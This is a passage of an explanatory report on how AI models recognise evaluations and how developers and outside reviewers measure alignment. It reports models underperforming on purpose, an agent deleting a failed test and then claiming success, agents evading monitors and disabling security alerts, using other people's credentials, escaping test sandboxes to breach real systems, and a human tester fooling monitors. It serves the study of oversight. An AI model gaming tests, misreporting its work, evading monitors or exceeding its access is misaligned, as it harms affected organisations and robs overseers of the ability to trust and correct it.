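| Underperforming to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The drop in the first row could mean either that the model learned to report honestly for good reasons or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI could not tell which, and was still working on a way to do so. The sandbagging scenario shows that safety training can also increase both metagaming and misbehaviour.

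A capable model has good reason to consider where a request comes from and how someone will use the answer, and OpenAI agrees that this reasoning, called metagaming, is harmless on its own. The concern is a model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check. That model might misbehave in a real setting where it believes nobody keeps logs, such as one with strict privacy rules.

A model that aims to please the grader is hard to identify from its behaviour, because whenever the grader rewards good work, it acts the same as a model that aims to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two motives by training a model on invented documents about what the grader rewards. The documents change the model's beliefs so that pleasing the grader conflicts with doing the task as intended.

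### Making tests more realistic

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues. Anthropic calls realistic tests for high-stakes misalignment "a central, but solvable, problem". It argues that even if developers perfectly understood a model's behaviour in contrived tests, they would still need to see how it acts in a realistic version of the most serious situations it will face. Many existing tests are far from realistic. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, leaves out the full results of a test of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for crimes. The test consisted of many similar variants of three stories, and the model often recognised them.

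Tests have to become more realistic as new models appear, since each company's newest model was its best at recognising tests in *EvalDetectBench*. Even text from real conversations may contain clues. Li and colleagues took real conversations, removed up to the last nine messages and had the model under test rewrite them. The judges' ratings still depended on which family of models was in the original conversation. Using conversations from the same family as the tested model helps, but a developer may not have any before release.

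Routine tasks, like those in Anthropic's Siren, are easier to make realistic than disasters such as a superhuman model escaping human control. The situations that matter most for superalignment may therefore be the ones a model most easily recognises as tests.

Developers can also build tests from real use or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in production. OpenAI still thinks tests based on production data are worthwhile, but has become much more cautious about overfitting to them. If a developer turns every misdeed it catches into a test and trains the model to pass, the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of misdeed that get caught.

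Even perfectly realistic tests would not solve metagaming. A model that mistakes a test for real use may behave well because it expects someone to monitor real use too. The test would then predict its behaviour only where it expects monitoring.

### Steering as a remedy

Testers can keep an unrealistic scenario and use steering to try to suppress the model's recognition that it is a test. This worked to some extent on Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI had mixed results with o3, both before and after safety training. Steering o3 towards "test" or "deployment" made its actions better in some evaluations and worse in others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. OpenAI concluded that the difference between tests and deployment was not the concept that mattered for o3. A model that reasons about oversight in every setting may have no single "this is a test" belief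 to suppress.

Testers also can't easily confirm that steering has worked. A model may mention a test less often because it no longer recognises it, or only because it no longer writes about it. In Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, which outputs a symbol when it recognises a test, steering reduced the rate of the symbol on the knowledge test only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Adding a sentence to the instructions stating that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.1%. The sentence is far easier to use than steering, but it works only if the model treats it as true. A model that often received this false assurance in tests could learn to disregard it.

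Steering can leave traces that a model can detect, which would give a superhuman model another clue that it was in a test. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a direction to their activations. On concepts they had not seen in training, the best model detected 95.5% of the interventions with no false alarms and named the concept 71.2% of the time. Because the models were trained to detect steering, the result does not show that ordinary models notice it. Detection also did not help the models resist steering, and they were easier to steer than the originals.

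Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

### Reading the reasoning

Researchers learned much of what they know about evaluation awareness by reading models' reasoning, which requires no special tools. If a model writes that it is behaving well because of a test, testers know to discount the result. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned tests so often.

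The method fails when a model stops writing such thoughts down. Developers could cause this by penalising the model for mentioning tests or oversight. OpenAI warns that such training may only teach a model to avoid detection, and that training against probes carries the same risk. It is therefore using today's readable reasoning to check new detection methods while that reasoning is still available. Even readable reasoning needs careful interpretation. For example, o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it, and OpenAI's researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review.

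The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning to detect what it is doing. In tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, it could evade the monitors. OpenAI had seen no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

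These findings mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other tests, it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests, so some of the improvement may be due to Astra recognising that it was being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's answers when the model reasoned at length.

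A monitor can also watch only a model's actions, ignoring its reasoning. Forkast reports that this worked better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for signs of misalignment. Such a monitor can catch a forbidden command whatever the model's reasoning, but it gives less warning. If a model behaves well only because it expects to be caught misbehaving, its actions will look the same as those of a model that would behave well unmonitored.

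## Evidence from deployment, incidents and outside reviews

A developer can check a test by comparing its results with what the same model does for real users. Agents leave records of their commands, so the developer can see whether a model that obeyed warnings in the test also obeys them in deployment. But these records cover only situations that have already come up, and a failure may have caused harm before anyone reads about it.

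### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and adversarial auditing.

A fixed test gives every model the same tasks, so OpenAI can compare generations, notice when a new version gets worse and check whether a fix worked. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* lists behaviours the tasks test for, such as acting without permission, revealing confidential information or hiding the obstacles that stopped an agent from finishing. The tests cover only the problems OpenAI already knows about and the settings it has chosen. A model may also recognise the pattern of a test and adjust its answers to get a high score.

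OpenAI starts looking for signs of bad behaviour during training, and uses what it finds to decide whether to continue, change or stop a run. It also monitors the agents its own staff use. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. The instruction was so ordinary that few test writers would have thought of the scenario.

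OpenAI also predicts how often a new model will misbehave after release by placing it in anonymised conversations from recent real use. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses and change its behaviour. Outsiders also have trouble checking this kind of evidence. OpenAI says in a separate post that because real conversations are private, the most informative data about a model is often available only to the company that built it.

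In adversarial auditing, AI agents with a large compute budget search for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. The results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and they do not show how often a failure occurs in real use, even when the number of attempts needed to find it is known.

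OpenAI considers audits, records of use and fixed tests more convincing together than any one of them alone. This is reasonable, because audits can find unexpected faults, records of use can show how common those faults are, and fixed tests can show whether repairs last. But OpenAI also warns that the reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough to trust the next.

After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is better evidence than a high test score because it compares test results with later behaviour in production. However, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring in the same period, so some of the improvement may have come from the new monitoring.

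Outsiders can sometimes get records of real use too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from agents used at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. At these rates, someone who ran five sessions a day would see a severe case of each kind about once every ten working days, though the sessions may not be typical of all coding work.

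### A test that models failed more often than real work

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models at OpenAI behaved worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of the usual fear about evaluation awareness. The test gives an agent a long task in which it comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen compared the results with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

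All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. A model that responded properly to 80% of real warnings would have responded properly to between 43% and 70% of the warnings in the test.

The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. But noticing the test does not seem to have caused the difference. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in an evaluation, success did not change significantly. When they also told agents what the evaluation measured, success shifted substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

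Grouping runs by the model's own guess about what was being tested shows a similar pattern. Success was 46.1% overall, 61.3% when the model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions. Warnings and planted instructions are easy to confuse because both are text that an agent finds during its work and that tells it to change course. An agent should obey a genuine warning but ignore a planted instruction, so mistaking the first for the second leads it to do the opposite of what the test rewards.

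This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both succeed at the average rates for right and wrong guesses, but one guesses correctly in 80% of runs and the other in 50%. The first would score about 54% and the second about 42%, even if they respected warnings equally well in real use, and a developer would probably conclude that the first was safer.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test situations with real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. For example, if the warnings in Codex were clearer than those in the test, models would do better in real use whether or not they thought they were being tested. A confusing scenario could also cause both a wrong guess and a failure, which would exaggerate the difference between 61.3% and 22.8%. The experiment with stated objectives is stronger evidence because the researchers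 chose what to tell each agent about the test, though the agent may not have believed it.

A developer relying on this test would have been too pessimistic, but the same mechanism could make a developer too optimistic on another test. If a model can easily tell that a scenario is about blackmail, it may refuse to blackmail anyone because it has guessed what the test is for. The study also measures a fairly common kind of decision, so a model that misbehaved only when it had a rare chance to do so undetected could still respect nearly every warning in the Codex records.

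Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose still failed in almost four out of ten runs, so misunderstanding the purpose cannot explain all the failures. OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between tests and production.

An experiment at Anthropic gives another example of a model that behaved worse when it expected to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it refused harmful requests from ordinary users as reliably as the normal version did. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

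Such failures could also occur in deployment, because a model that mistakes real work for a graded task may behave as it does in tests. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, some models wrote that they were being evaluated in nearly a quarter of real cases.

### Tests that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Kumari, OpenAI reported that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and had tried to reach information about it. In its August investigation of the attack, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked,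 and this metagaming led them to leave the test environment.

The evaluation depended on an isolated environment, but the models could escape it. Tests of hacking ability are especially likely to have this problem, because a model that does well on them is also better at breaking out of the test environment.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in the review, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the environment had been left connected to the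 internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it.

Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
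| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not | Released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, but stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth | Broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task |

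Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information, because the company had assumed that they could not reach anything real. It had also wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. A model that believed this had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat optimistic about progress, because only the newest of the three models had stopped.

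Anthropic revised this view after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

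To test what Mythos 5 believed, Anthropic's researchers restarted it at chosen points in its transcript and edited the evidence it could see. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown single results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests the task had biased how the model read evidence it could otherwise interpret correctly.

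Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped attacking in the original July run, but when the run was restarted, it carried on attacking in most of the new runs. A developer who had seen only the original run would have wrongly concluded that the model usually stopped.

Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to measurements of evaluation awareness that count statements in a model's reasoning, including Hsu and Arnesen's, because a model that writes "this is a simulation" may believe it or may be using it as an excuse to continue.

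### What the incidents changed about testing

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how the models would behave when they had the opportunity, because most runs may never have offered one. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

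Those rates may overstate the danger from the two newer models, which took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The researchers cannot easily test whether the models would act the same way on real systems, because the test would put those systems at risk.

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, but expects that other gaps remain. It says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem.

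Some of the other changes address dangers from the tests themselves. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review. It has since made its test environments more secure, increased monitoring and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Developers remove those safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so the test environment has to provide the protection instead.

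Anthropic also ran its monitors on the incidents to see whether they would have helped. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the auto mode described earlier would have blocked two of them. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. It accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk, which shows that an overseer relying on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes.

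Anthropic's much larger search gives some reassurance. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but four cases are a small sample. Claude could also have missed cases in which another Claude model gave a convincing excuse, as the monitor did with Mythos 5.

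### Combining weak evidence into a verdict

Developers cannot wait for a perfect test before deciding whether to use a model, so they combine several kinds of imperfect evidence, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. The August 2026 edition covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating in that edition from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. An earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview had described the model's overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models, and Anthropic said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low.

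Anthropic's February 2026 edition begins its argument about sabotage by a model with what people should expect before testing it, based on experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. It then argues that tests of the model before release found limited misalignment in certain contexts but no dangerous, coherent goals. The August edition also relies on several lines of evidence.

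A simple calculation shows why combining evidence can work and how it can go wrong. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerously misaligned. It then makes three reassuring observations, each of which is three times as likely if the model is safe. In Bayes' rule, each independent observation divides the odds of danger by three:

odds of danger afterwards = (1/9) × (1/3) × (1/3) × (1/3) = 1/243

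The probability of danger falls to about 0.4%. But if the three observations would all look reassuring for the same mistaken reason, they provide no more evidence than one would. The odds are then 1/27 and the probability is about 3.6%, about nine times as high.

Evaluation awareness could undermine several kinds of safety evidence at once. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand the company's monitoring better, than researchers believe. A model with both abilities could look safe in its tests and in its monitoring records. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also intends to maintain parallel lines of argument, which help most when they do not depend on the model being unaware. One such argument is that it is difficult to create a misaligned model on purpose. A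 model under test cannot influence this evidence, although the evidence may not carry over to much more capable models.

A report's conclusions can also go out of date quickly. The August report covers the period up to July 15, nine days before Anthropic identified the first three intrusions. Anthropic later wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures could be.

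Readers also depend on the developer to choose the evidence honestly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it could have kept private. He was moderately reassured by the August edition, on the assumption that the company had not silently omitted the worst of what it knew. An outside reviewer can test that assumption only with access to non-public material.

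For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that this report generally presented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved it in places. Reviews like these can find a weak step in an argument or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. They are less likely to find a fault that the company missed, because the reviewers mostly work with evidence the company has collected.

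### Developers testing each other

Outsiders can also collect their own evidence. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their alignment tests on each other's released models. Claude refused to answer many of the questions in OpenAI's test for made-up facts. The exchange was a useful check against overfitting because neither company had developed its models to pass the other's private tests.

Anthropic used automated agents to generate thousands of conversations in unusual settings. It also used hand-built fictional scenarios in which a model could choose to do harm, and ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. If all 50 investigations of a model had found nothing, the model could still have misbehaved in up to about 6% of similar ones, by the 3/n rule. Repeating the exchange with more investigations would lower this bound but would not help with kinds of failure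 that neither company thought to look for.

The two companies also compete for customers, so each has a reason to look hard for faults in the other's models. But they share many methods and assumptions. Outside tests also cannot show how a model behaves in a company's internal work, where agents may have more permissions and fewer safeguards.

### Assessors inside the company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act outside their developers' control. METR stated that the companies had removed no information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such statements help readers because they cannot otherwise tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or a serious doubt.

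A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misaligned model, the researcher managed to disable or fool existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) therefore concluded that doing this would be very hard for current models.

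METR's conclusion depends on models planning where a monitor can read the plan, and on the monitor judging it correctly. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, which casts doubt on the first condition. The Mythos 5 incident casts doubt on the second, because a monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted its excuse. METR's conclusion was about the models of its time, and extending it to superhuman ones would be risky.

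METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic promised METR as much time as it considers necessary, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The extra transcripts let METR look for incidents that Anthropic did not identify.

At OpenAI, Transluce is one of the outside organisations in the embedded assessments that began in November 2026. Its agreement gives it six weeks inside the company, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

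- Transluce can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. It can also review selected private tests, many past transcripts and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.
- It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
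- OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. It pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff for the assessment.
- Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information before publication.
- Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

Under these terms, an assessor that receives a selection of tests and transcripts may be unable to tell whether the selection is representative, even if nobody intended to mislead it. OpenAI's control over staff and access also gives it influence over an assessment of its own work. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public oversight. It hopes to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

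The agreement limits some of these problems. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. If a restriction meaningfully affects the conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly, though readers may still not know what was left out.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to offset. Developers often use their newest models internally before the public can try them, which is when an independent warning would be most useful. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model. Anthropic chose to disclose what the model had done, but an assessor working under Transluce's terms could not have published its own findings about it.
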